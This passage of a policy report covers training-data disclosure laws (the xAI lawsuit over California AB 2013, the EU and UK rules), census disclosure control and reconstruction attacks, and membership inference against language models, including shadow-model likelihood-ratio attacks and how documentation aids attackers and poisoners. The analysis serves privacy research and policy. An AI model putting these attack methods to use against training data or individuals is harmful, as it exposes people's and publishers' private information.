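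xAI's best example of their value concerns legal data. Many developers collect text from the websites of courts. One that also collects it from Justia, a free legal information site, might build a better model, and a rival that read "Justia" in a public summary could go and collect the same pages. This is plausible, because a source can be hard to think of and easy to copy. The argument is weaker for size, since the law accepts ranges, and it is hard to see what a rival would do with a phrase like "trillions of tokens". Cleaning methods could be very valuable in detail, but the law asks only whether and why a developer cleaned its data.

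In its motion, xAI treats questions about copyrighted material, personal information and data cleaning as a threat to its secrets only if they require more than a "yes" or "no". It had also published a short summary on December 30, 2025, which it says reveals no trade secrets. xAI fears that California will find that summary inadequate and demand more.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries of their training data, which makes xAI's fear of exposing secrets harder to sustain. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts those summaries, xAI would have to explain why a similar one would expose its secrets when its competitors' summaries exposed none of theirs. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks xAI probably does have valuable secrets about training data, but doubts that a high-level summary would expose them. Sokhansanj sees more merit in xAI's complaint that the law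 reaches back to 2022. xAI began building its datasets in 2023, before legislators had proposed the bill, so it couldn't have planned around the disclosure rule.

xAI also makes two arguments that do not depend on trade secrets. One is that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. The other is that the law is too vague, because it never defines "dataset" and a company cannot tell whether its summary should be "100 words or 100 pages".

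### The March ruling and the appeal

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on March 4, 2026. In his order, he criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI had acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap, but according to PPC Land, it had not alleged that its own were unique or unusual in size, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, so xAI might do better with specific evidence.

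xAI came closest to winning on free speech. US courts apply a demanding test to most laws that compel speech and a milder one to laws about commercial information. The judge thought the milder test probably applied, because the summaries help people decide which AI product to use. xAI had argued that no consumer could learn anything useful from them, which the judge found hard to believe. Even so, the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win this claim, since California had not yet shown that the law demanded no more than necessary. On vagueness, the judge observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

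On appeal, xAI argued that California's only justification for the law was "consumer curiosity", which the lower court had agreed was not enough, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replied that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. It also argued that xAI had still not identified any secret that the law would make it publish. xAI answered that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

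At the hearing on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, Popular AI reports. The question is fair, because the law's list of topics is explicitly not exhaustive. The court had not ruled ten days later. Its decision will concern only whether to suspend the law while the case continues, and developers still have to comply until it rules.

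Legal experts worry that a broad ruling for the company could undermine other AI transparency laws across the United States, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. SB 53, a California law on the safety of advanced AI, already takes a narrower approach by letting developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. AB 2013 has no such provision, which makes it simpler to read but easier to challenge in court.

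### Attempts to give copyright holders an answer

Neither law gives the novelist the reply they want about their own book, but a Californian bill would have. AGORA's *California AB 412* (2025) describes a duty to document the copyrighted material used in training, to let rights owners ask about their works, and to reply within 30 days. This would have been a form of membership access. A California State Assembly committee reproduced a statement in which the bill's author complained that developers often use copyrighted material without crediting or paying its owners. AGORA now lists the bill as defunct.

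The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposed A.B. 412 in 2025. It argued that developers could not reliably identify every copyrighted work in their data, and that a duty to try would be ruinous for small companies while the largest could afford it. This is a strong objection to requiring a complete list, because ownership records are patchy and a web crawl contains billions of pages. It is weaker against a duty to answer requests, because the novelist could supply the text of the book and the developer would only have to search for it. But a search service costs money to run, and a small team might not have kept a searchable copy of its data.

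The UK government has also resisted a disclosure duty. In a consultation that began in December 2024, it proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, along with more transparency about what developers used. The House of Lords voted several times in 2025 to add a transparency duty to a data bill, but the government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove the duty. The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to report on copyright and AI, including how developers disclose the works they use, but did not require developers to disclose anything.

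### Whether the rules consider attackers

In its notice, the Commission weighs disclosure against "trade secrets and confidential business information". The notice does not discuss data poisoning, membership inference or extraction. It treats privacy as a reason to publish more, because a summary may help people exercise their rights over their personal data. The closest it comes to a privacy safeguard is having developers describe the service that collected user data rather than the people who used it.

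AB 2013 doesn't mention these attacks either. Its exemptions for security and defence suggest that legislators saw some risk in disclosure, but the exemptions depend on a system's purpose. The developer of an exempt system can withhold everything, even harmless facts such as the year it began collecting data, while the developer of an ordinary chatbot has no exemption for a detail that might help an attacker. The chatbot developer can in practice protect such a detail by keeping its summary vague, but it can hide embarrassing details the same way.

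In the debate over AB 2013, safety has come up mainly as an argument for disclosure. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against AI models that help people make biological or chemical weapons. Without transparency, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed that data. But they would learn little about this under the current rules. The European form covers the removal of illegal content, which usually doesn't include published virology papers. In California, a developer could write that it had removed dangerous material without stating what it removed or how.

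Rules designed to protect trade secrets cover what a competitor would want, which may differ from what an attacker would want. Both laws let developers withhold the exact mix of training data, which is valuable to a rival laboratory. But the European form requires developers to publish the names of hundreds of thousands of the most heavily crawled websites, which could interest someone who wants to plant text in a future model.

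## How statistical agencies weigh disclosure against confidentiality

California and the EU tell developers what to publish, but neither gives them a way to calculate how much a published figure reveals. Statistical agencies have worked on that problem for more than fifty years. The US Census Bureau, for example, promises to keep people's and firms' answers confidential, and then publishes billions of numbers calculated from those answers.

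### Identity, attribute and inferential disclosure

Statisticians use "disclosure" to mean a leak, which they try to prevent. An identity disclosure happens when someone links a record to a named person, and this can happen even after the names are deleted. *Database Security and Confidentiality* (Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes, 2004) gives the example of health insurance records that include each subscriber's demographic details and employer. Someone could match those details against a marketing database that includes names.

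An attribute disclosure reveals a fact about a person or firm, even if nobody finds that person's or firm's record. Duncan and colleagues imagine a table of companies' research spending by county and product. The entry for business-planning software in King County, Washington, would cover several firms, but Microsoft would account for most of the spending, so competitors could use the total to estimate Microsoft's spending.

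An inferential disclosure lets someone estimate a protected fact more accurately than before. The Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius gave the broadest definition in *Towards a Methodology for Statistical Disclosure Control* (1977), under which a disclosure occurs if anyone can determine a value more accurately with the statistics than without them.

If a statistic counted as a disclosure whenever it helped someone guess a fact about a person, almost every useful statistic would be one. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents described themselves in the 2020 census as White and no other race, so anyone who guesses that a particular resident is White will probably be right. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, argue that this isn't a breach, because the guess would be just as good if that resident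 had never answered the census. They count an inference as a breach only if it depends on the person's own answers.

The same test applies to the Harbour Gazette's court report. If a developer states that it trained on most of the Gazette's archive, readers can guess that the report was included, but they would make the same guess if the developer had left it out. A yes-or-no answer about the report, however, depends only on whether the developer trained on it.

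### Why hiding one number means hiding others

Ivan Fellegi, a statistician at Statistics Canada, showed in *On the Question of Statistical Confidentiality* (1972) that tables can be safe individually and still reveal someone's data when a reader adds or subtracts them. Agencies therefore check the individual numbers and what readers could calculate by combining them.

The simplest check is a threshold rule, under which an agency hides any total with too few contributors, often fewer than three. With only two contributors, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's exactly.

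Suppose a developer states that it licensed 40.0 billion tokens of news from five publishers. This passes a threshold of three publishers. But the largest publisher supplied 30 billion tokens, the second-largest 7 billion, and the other three only 3 billion together. The second-largest can subtract its own 7 billion from the total and learn that the largest supplied at most 33 billion, which is only 10% above the true figure.

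A dominance rule is meant to catch such cases. Under this rule, an agency hides a total if the largest contributor, or the largest few, supplied more than a set percentage. With a limit of 70% for the largest, it would hide the licensed news total, because one publisher supplied 75%. A variant called the p-percent rule tests the subtraction directly. If T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the total is unsafe when:

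T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left side is the amount everyone else supplied, here 3 billion, which equals the error in the second publisher's estimate. If p is 15, the right side is 4.5 billion, which is larger, so the agency hides the total. Agencies usually keep p secret because a reader who knew it could narrow the range further.

Hiding the total may not be enough if it belongs to a larger table. Suppose the developer had planned to publish this one, in billions of tokens:

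| | Licensed | Crawled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 40 | 260 | 300 |
| Books | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Academic papers | 35 | 125 | 160 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

If the developer removes only the 40, a reader can recover it by subtracting 260 from 300. Removing the 260 as well isn't enough, because the reader can still subtract 25 and 35 from the "licensed" column's total of 100. So the developer must also remove another number from that column, such as licensed books. Crawled books must then go too, since the reader could otherwise subtract that number from the total for books to recover licensed books. Statisticians call these extra removals complementary suppression.

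The developer has now removed four of the six numbers in the body of the table to protect one of them. A careful reader can still work out that licensed news is between 25 billion and 65 billion, because licensed news and licensed books add up to 65 billion and all books come to 40 billion.

### Comparing one summary with the next

Readers can also estimate a new source's contribution by comparing successive summaries. Suppose the developer's first summary reports 40.0 billion tokens from five news publishers, and its next reports 41.2 billion from six. If the first five supplied the same text as before, the new publisher supplied about 1.2 billion tokens, or between 1.1 and 1.3 billion allowing for rounding. If that publisher had announced its deal in the press, readers could identify it as the source of those tokens.

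Two training data summaries might each pass a statistical agency's tests but reveal confidential information when compared, so a developer has to check each new summary against all the earlier ones. Developers that release several models a year give readers many pairs to compare.

Rounding protects small contributors better than large ones. The Gazette's 40,000 articles, at about 750 tokens each, come to 0.03 billion tokens. If the Gazette were the sixth publisher, adding it would raise the exact total from 40.00 billion to 40.03 billion, but both summaries would show 40.0 billion. Readers would learn only that the Gazette had supplied less than 0.1 billion.

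Broad bands protect large contributors too. A developer that reports "10 to 100 billion tokens" both times reveals little about the newcomer's size, and the European form's bands are even wider. But the boundaries need to stay the same. If a developer reports 10 to 50 billion one year and 40 to 100 billion the next for an unchanged total, readers can work out that the total is between 40 and 50 billion.

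### The risk-utility map

An agency can also release a sample of its records or add random errors, which statisticians call noise. *Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility* (Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes, 2001) proposed a chart for comparing such options, called the risk-utility map. It plots each possible release by its disclosure risk and its usefulness.

They derived formulas for added noise. Suppose a database holds n values with variance σ², a measure of how spread out they are, and the agency adds a random error with variance λ² to each value. An honest user wants to know the population's average. A "data snooper" wants one person's value and, in the worst case, knows which record belongs to that person. Usefulness (U) and risk (R) are each 1 divided by the average squared error, so a higher number means a more accurate estimate:

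U = n / (σ² + λ²)

R = 1 / λ²

With 200 records, a variance of 1 and no noise, U is 200 and R is infinite, because the snooper can read the exact value. If the agency adds noise with a variance of 0.2, U falls to 167 and R to 5. The honest user loses only a sixth of the usefulness because the errors largely cancel out over 200 records, which they can't do for a snooper looking at a single record.

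A snooper who can't tell which record belongs to the target can do little better than guess the average. In the same example, this makes R about 1 even without noise. Duncan and colleagues conclude that stopping snoopers from locating a record is very valuable. The formulas also show that adding more noise is pointless once the noise's variance slightly exceeds that of the data, because even a snooper who knows the right record would then do better to guess the average.

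Real data can be harder to protect. In an experiment that Duncan and colleagues plotted on their map, two researchers added noise to 64,998 records from a US housing survey, then tried to re-identify 771 people or households whose combinations of answers were unusual. Their software correctly matched 10% to 17% of them at every level of noise. Increasing λ² beyond about 0.2 made the data much less useful but hardly any safer.

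In *Risk-Utility Paradigms for Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (2011), the statisticians Lawrence Cox, Alan Karr and Satkartar Kinney objected that such maps show agencies "how to think, but not how to act". An agency can use the map to discard any release that is both riskier and less useful than another, but the map doesn't show how much risk to accept when choosing among the rest. A release's position on the map also depends on how the agency measures risk and usefulness. For example, an exact total for licensed news is useful to an economist but not to a novelist who wants to know about one book.

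### Reconstructing records from totals

Agencies long assumed that tables were safer than the records behind them. In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that this assumption fails if an agency answers too many questions too accurately. They considered a database with one yes-or-no fact about each of n people. An attacker can ask how many people in any group have a "yes", and each answer contains a small error. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of n (100 for a database of 10,000 people), an attacker who asks enough questions can recover almost the whole database.

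The attacker treats each answer as an equation and looks for a set of records that satisfies all of them within the permitted error. Dinur and Nissim proved that any such set is nearly identical to the real one.

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 US census, which gave an attacker many equations about the 308.7 million people counted. Many of the statistics described single census blocks, the smallest areas the Bureau uses, some of which have only one resident. The Bureau released individual records for only a 10% sample, and those records identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It protected the block tables mainly by swapping, which meant exchanging some households' locations before calculating the totals.

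Abowd and colleagues, who were Bureau employees or contractors, tested whether they could reconstruct the records from the tables. The final version of their study appeared in a journal in 2025. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, which covered block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Each published count is a sum over residents, so the tables for a block form a system of equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. Commercial optimisation software found records that satisfied the equations.

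One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. Census tables showed that 12 were Black, four were White and none were Hispanic. Other tables broke these groups down by sex and age, and only one set of 16 records fitted all the tables. That set included only one man aged 67 to 69, and he was White. Anyone who knew that man's name, address and age could therefore learn how he had described his race to the census.

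The researchers then calculated how far two solutions for the same block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution existed. An attacker could confirm this from public data alone, although the solutions gave most adults' ages only in ranges. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ from the swapped file the Bureau had used to make the tables. An earlier attempt that left out two of the tables on race had found a single solution for only 82.9 million people, so adding those tables exposed about 14.3 million more.

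The reconstructed records had no names, so the researchers matched them by block, sex and age to two lists of named people. One list came from four commercial data companies. The other came from the census's own files and represented a very well-informed attacker. The researchers then compared the race and ethnicity in each matched record with the person's real answers. The attacker was right in 41.2% of attempts with the commercial list and 77.9% with the census list.

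### The dispute over the census attack

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, population researchers at the University of Minnesota, thought the Bureau's early results proved much less than they seemed. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), they compared the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. Their simulation suggested that most of the matches would have happened by chance.

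For the population as a whole, the Bureau's later figures support them. With the commercial list, guessing the most common race and ethnicity in each block would have been right 45.9% of the time, more often than the reconstruction. With the better list, guessing would have been right 76.6% of the time, only slightly less often than the reconstruction. However, Abowd and colleagues criticise the simulation for letting one real record match several guesses, which inflated its success rate.

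Their main answer concerns 3.4 million people who differed from their neighbours. Each lived in a block with only one solution, was the only person of their sex and age group there, and did not share the block's most common race and ethnicity. With the better list, the attacker tried to match 2.42 million of them and was right 95.2% of the time. Guessing the most common answer was right for only 2.5%, and guessing in proportion to the block's population was right for 20.2%. With the commercial list, the attacker tried to match only 587,000 but was right just as often.

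Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, who study data privacy, objected that many different sets of records might fit the same tables, so the attacker couldn't tell which was real. They also argued that reconstructing a record is different from identifying a person. For 97 million people, only one set of records fits the tables, which is a good answer to the first objection. That objection is still partly valid for the other 211 million, although the 20.1% limit means that most of their records must be right too. The second objection is correct, which is why the attacker needed a list of names.

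The attack therefore added little to what a neighbour could guess about a typical resident, but for some people in small minorities it revealed almost as much as the confidential file would have. A national average doesn't show this difference. The researchers tested only race and ethnicity, which many people don't regard as secret. They suggest that a similar attack could reveal whether someone's child was adopted or whether a household had more people than its lease allowed, but they did not try this.

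### Differential privacy and its cost

For the 2020 census, the Bureau adopted differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect what an agency publishes. A random procedure M satisfies it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Differential privacy limits how much more likely any result can be with a person's record than without it. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit. If ε is 0.1, including the record can make a result at most 11% more likely, and if ε is 1, up to 2.7 times as likely.

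An agency can meet this standard by adding noise. One person can change a count by at most 1, so noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with an average size of 1/ε is enough. When ε is 0.5, the average error is 2, which is negligible for a city of 80,000 people but large for a block of 8. Each extra statistic about the same people adds to the total ε, so the agency sets a budget and divides it among its tables. This lets it track the accumulating disclosure risk that Fellegi and Dinur and Nissim had warned about.

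Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 system to the 2010 data and repeated their attack. They also tried swapping more households. The results below are for the 3.4 million most exposed people, with the better list of names:

| Protection | Matches attempted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 tables as published | 2.42 million | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 3.19 million | 97.4% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 2.01 million | 77.9% |
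| 2020 system, with differential privacy | 0.67 million | 21.8% |
| None (guessing from the block's proportions) | 2.42 million | 20.2% |

With differential privacy, the attacker did little better than guessing, but the records became much less accurate. After swapping in 2010, 96.4% of records matched the original answers on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity, compared with 36.7% under the 2020 system. The match rate fell from 74.0% to 8.0% in blocks with fewer than 10 people, and from 99.3% to 77.0% in blocks with at least 1,000.

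Whether the loss of accuracy was acceptable depends on how people use the data. Abowd and colleagues maintain that the data remained accurate enough for drawing voting districts. Kenny and colleagues concluded in 2021 that a test version was not accurate enough for this. Ruggles argued in *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong* (2024) that the Census Bureau had damaged data on small places to counter a threat it had not demonstrated.

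The formal guarantee was also weaker than the term "differential privacy" might suggest. For the 2020 redistricting tables about people, the Bureau set ε at 17.14, using a slightly looser version of the standard definition. Under the standard definition, that value would allow a result to be about 28 million times as likely with a person's record as without it. The simulated attack is therefore better evidence of protection than the value of ε, but only for the kind of attack the researchers tried.

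### The American ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the US Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned the Bureau from adding noise to its statistical products. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) tells staff to try coarsening first, which means rounding numbers or grouping them into broader categories, and to suppress numbers only as a last resort. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can use neither swapping, its main protection in 2010, nor the noise that replaced it.

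The Bureau gives accuracy and public trust as the reasons for the change. It acknowledges that coarsening and suppression can reduce the detail available about small areas and groups. The change does not affect statistics it has already published, and outside researchers who work in its secure data centres can still use noise in their own reports.

The Census Bureau plans to publish a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to complete the transition for its largest annual survey, the American Community Survey, by 2029. In August, the Census Bureau (2026) had not yet decided when to release that survey's latest one-year estimates. On October 13, the Census State Data Centers (2026) reported that the sample of individual records and the five-year estimates still had no release date. The one-year estimates came out on October 29 and were the first estimates from the survey since the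 ban (Census State Data Centers, 2026).

*An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), which other leading computer scientists co-signed, describes the permitted methods as techniques from the early 1970s. Dwork, a pioneer of differential privacy, expects less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau closer to its 1980 standards, which the Bureau itself had called insufficient. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Desfontaines argues that taking away a tool does not remove the trade-off between useful statistics and privacy protection. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that Bureau leaders told statisticians in August that they were not discontinuing any products.

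The critics have strong evidence about small areas. Abowd and colleagues had tested a version of the 1980 suppression rules on the 2010 census and found that it would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that states need for drawing districts. That version did not even include complementary suppression, so it offered no provable defence against reconstruction. The order doesn't override the confidentiality laws, so the Bureau will probably have to publish less about small places or find a much better way to coarsen the data. National figures should suffer far less because they combine so many people.

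### Applying these methods to training data

Published statistics can expose individual sources of training data in the same way. A developer might publish harmless-looking counts of its sources by language, by subject and by year, and a reader who combined them might find that exactly one source was an Irish-language health forum from 2016. As in the census, the risk is greatest for unusual entries, so that forum is much easier to identify than a large English-language newspaper.

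Differential privacy is harder to transfer because it depends on what counts as one record. In a census, each person has one record, but the Gazette has 40,000 articles, and the defendant in the court report may appear in several reprints. If a developer limits the effect of one article to an ε of 0.001, the limit for the whole archive is 40,000 times as large, or 40. An ε of 40 gives the Gazette almost no protection as a publisher, even though each article is very well protected.

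Agencies also control everything that leaves their databases, whereas a developer releases a model as well as a summary. The model itself discloses information about its training data, because it is computed from that data and anyone with access can query it repeatedly. Omitting a publisher's share of the data from the summary achieves little if the model reproduces that publisher's articles. An attacker attempting membership inference can also often learn much more from the model than from published totals.

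Another difference is that people rarely want the census to identify them, while sources of training data may want developers to name them. A publisher might want credit, and a novelist whose book a developer used without permission needs the developer to admit it. As a partial precedent, statistical agencies sometimes publish a total dominated by one firm after that firm waives its protection. A developer could ask its largest news publisher for the same permission, but the publisher could not give it for the people in its articles.

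This theory does not cover data poisoning. Duncan and colleagues' data snooper reads published statistics to learn about someone and is not trying to change the next census. The facts most useful to a poisoner, such as exact filter settings, are not about any person or firm, so a developer that relied only on the methods in this section could publish those facts and record the disclosure risk as zero.

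## Membership inference: finding out whether a record was used

*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that the averages geneticists published about groups of people can reveal whether a particular person took part in a study. A study of a disease might report, for example, that 41% of the patients' copies of a gene marker were of type A. These averages covered hundreds or thousands of people, so they had seemed much safer than census tables, which can expose people by describing a block with only one resident.

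### A person's DNA in a published average

Homer and colleagues wanted to help forensic scientists detect one person's DNA on a surface that many people had touched. Their method uses positions in the genome where people commonly differ. Everyone has two copies of most positions, so a person's share of type A at any one of them is 0%, 50% or 100%. Let Y be that share, M the average in the mixture or study, and P the average in a reference population of similar ancestry. For each position, the method calculates:

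D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

D is positive if the person is closer to the study than to the reference population. If P is 40%, M is 41% and Y is 100%, D is 60 − 59, or 1 percentage point. One such difference doesn't show that the person took part, because two groups of people always differ a little by chance. But each participant shifts the study's average slightly towards their own DNA at every position, and these shifts add up over hundreds of thousands of positions.

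The researchers tested this on laboratory mixtures of DNA from known people. In every mixture of more than 40 people, they identified all the contributors and nobody else, even when a contributor had supplied well under 1% of the DNA. In mixtures of two people, they also identified the contributors' close relatives, so an attacker could sometimes detect a person from a parent's DNA.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed files of averages from its public databases on August 25, four days before the study was published (NIH, 2008). Scientists could still apply to a committee for access. NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) explains that an attacker with a detailed scan of someone's DNA could work out whether that person was among a study's patients or its comparison group. The agency thought few people outside research would have such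 a scan, but it expected the technology to spread.

Ten years later, NIH reversed most of this decision. According to its *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018), open access to the averages had great potential benefits and posed a low risk to privacy. The agency kept protections for studies of isolated populations and of rare or stigmatising traits. In *Access to Genomic Summary Results*, NIH wrote that it knew of no case outside research in which anyone had used averages to match a person to a study. This is fairly good evidence that the risk is low, since journals had kept publishing such averages throughout the decade, but it isn't conclusive, because a victim would probably never find out.

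NIH treats a trained AI model more like the original records than like a table of averages. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NIH, 2025) allows scientists who train a generative model on restricted genomic data to share the model only with collaborators who are also approved to use that data. In contrast, a draft NIH policy (2025) gives averages as an example of data that typically should not need controls.

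### How the attack works on a model

Researchers define membership inference as a game. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) describes a version in which a challenger trains a model on a random sample of records and then flips a coin. The challenger picks a record from the training set (a "member") if the coin lands heads, or a record from the same population but outside the training set (a "non-member") if it lands tails. The attacker sees the record, queries the model and guesses whether the record is a member.

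The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. In *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the attacker's advantage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is zero for someone who guesses at random. Many papers instead report the AUC, which is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

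The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they trained on, but they also have a low loss on any text that is easy to predict. If the Harbour Gazette's court report consists mostly of standard legal phrases, its loss will be low whether or not the developer used it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that this gives the attack a high false-positive rate.

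A stronger attack works out what loss to expect. The attacker trains reference models, also called shadow models, which imitate the target. Some train on the record and the others don't. In the likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, the attacker fits one bell curve to the scores of the models that trained on the record and another to the scores of those that did not. The attacker then calculates:

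Λ = (likelihood of the target's score if the record was in the data) / (likelihood if it was not)

Suppose the court report's loss averages 2.9 in the reference models that trained on it and 3.1 in the others, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target model's loss is 2.95, Λ is about 2.7, so this loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the developer used the report as if it didn't. The reference models serve the same purpose as the reference population in the DNA test, because they show what the attacker would see if the record had made no difference.

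An average such as the AUC can hide whether an attack identifies any members reliably, which is what matters most to an attacker or a victim. If an attacker tests a million articles that a developer did not use, a false-positive rate of 10% would wrongly flag 100,000 of them, and nobody could trust any single result. A rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 1,000. Researchers therefore often report how many members an attack finds when its false-positive rate is held at 0.1% or lower. An attack that finds only a few members at that rate can still be serious for them. Chen and colleagues found that the records that were hardest for image models to learn were the most exposed, much as the census attack worked best on people who differed from their neighbours.

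### Results on language models

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Pythia's training data is public, so the researchers knew which records it included. They took members from the training set and non-members from a test set that the dataset's creators had set aside from the same sources.

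The attacks did little better than guessing. On Wikipedia articles, the loss attack on the largest model had an AUC of 0.516, and an attack with one reference model reached 0.579. The AUC rose above 0.6 only on computer code.

Duan and colleagues give two explanations. One is that developers usually train a language model on an enormous dataset and show it most documents about once, so a single document has little effect. The other is that a non-member may contain a lot of text that the model has already trained on. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the non-member Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data.

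But these attacks were fairly weak because none used a large set of purpose-built reference models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a stronger attack would succeed. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 reference models for each main attack. Using 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

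LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the researchers trained the models in the usual way, with one pass through the data. The highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the AUC for the largest model was 0.553. In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 records that the attack ranked as most likely to be members were in fact members. Guessing would have found about 500. For many records, the attack's answer could change if the researchers retrained the model with the data in a different order.

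Repeating training data made the attack much more successful. One model's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers trained it twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. Another's rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Developers of real models also often repeat the pages they consider best, and Olmo 3's developers repeated some up to seven times.

The models in this study were also far smaller than the leading ones. The attack found more members when Hayes and colleagues increased the size of the model and kept the amount of data fixed, but there was no steady trend when they increased both together. Their results therefore show that a near-ideal attack on an ordinary small model was unreliable, but not how exposed the largest models are.

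### Fine-tuned models and shared datasets

Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, carries a higher risk. The dataset may contain only a few thousand records, and developers often train on it several times. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) argues that researchers have exaggerated the threat from most privacy attacks, but accepts that fine-tuned language models are far more vulnerable than pretrained ones.

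The risk also grows when a developer trains several models on the same data. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses one collection of faces to build separate models for estimating age, gender and race. An attacker can query all of them about the same photograph and combine the answers. On the UTKFace collection, this correctly identified whether a photograph had been used in training 86.9% of the time, beating the best attack on any single model by 18.4%. The improvement was 9.8% for language models fine-tuned on blog posts.

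The likelihood ratio explains why. If one model gives a ratio of 2.7 for the court report and two others independently give the same, the attacker can multiply the three ratios and get about 20. But models with shared data leak overlapping information, so the combined ratio will usually be lower. Huang and colleagues found that the attack improved most when the models did very different jobs. They also proved that access to one more model never hurts an attacker who makes the best use of the answers.

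### What documentation adds

To build good reference models, an attacker needs data similar to the target model's training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) lists this among the reasons that strong attacks on pretrained models remain difficult. A source list with exact shares would help an attacker who, knowing that a model's data was 76% web pages and 14% academic papers, could assemble a similar mix. Knowing which filters were applied to the data would improve the match.

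But this can help an attacker only so much. Hayes and colleagues gave their attacker almost everything that documentation could provide, since the reference models had the same design as the target and drew their data from the same pool. The attack was still unreliable after one pass. An attacker on a leading model would also have to pay for many training runs. An attacker could copy a small fine-tuned model cheaply, and each record has more influence on it, so exact details of the fine-tuning data are more useful to this attacker than exact details of the pretraining data. Disclosing that two models share a dataset could also help the attacker choose which models to combine.

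Documentation also changes how likely the attacker should think it is that a record was in the data before running any test. If p is this prior probability, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, the chance that a flagged record really is a member is:

(p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose a test flags 1% of members and 0.1% of non-members, and an attacker runs it on 100,000 articles. If the developer trained on 1,000 of them, the test flags 10 members and 99 non-members, so only about 9% of the flagged articles are members. If the developer trained on 50,000 of them, the test flags 500 members and 50 non-members, so about 91% are members.

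| What the attacker knows | Chance before the test | Chance after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| The court report is in Common Crawl, and the developer kept about one page in a hundred | 1% | 9% |
| The developer used a tenth of the Gazette's articles | 10% | 53% |
| The developer used half of them | 50% | 91% |
| The developer used nine-tenths of them | 90% | 99% |

A positive result multiplies the odds by ten in every row, so the differences between rows come from the documentation. The European form's list of websites omits how much a developer took from each site, so an attacker could not use it to work out which of the last three rows applied. With a count of articles from each site, the attacker could. The count would also let the Gazette's editor estimate how much of the archive the developer had used.

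However, this test misses 99% of members. A hostile neighbour who cares only about the court report will therefore usually get a negative result, which lowers a 50% chance that the report was used to just 49.8%. The attack is more useful to someone who has thousands of possible targets and doesn't mind which ones it identifies.

### Success that comes from dates

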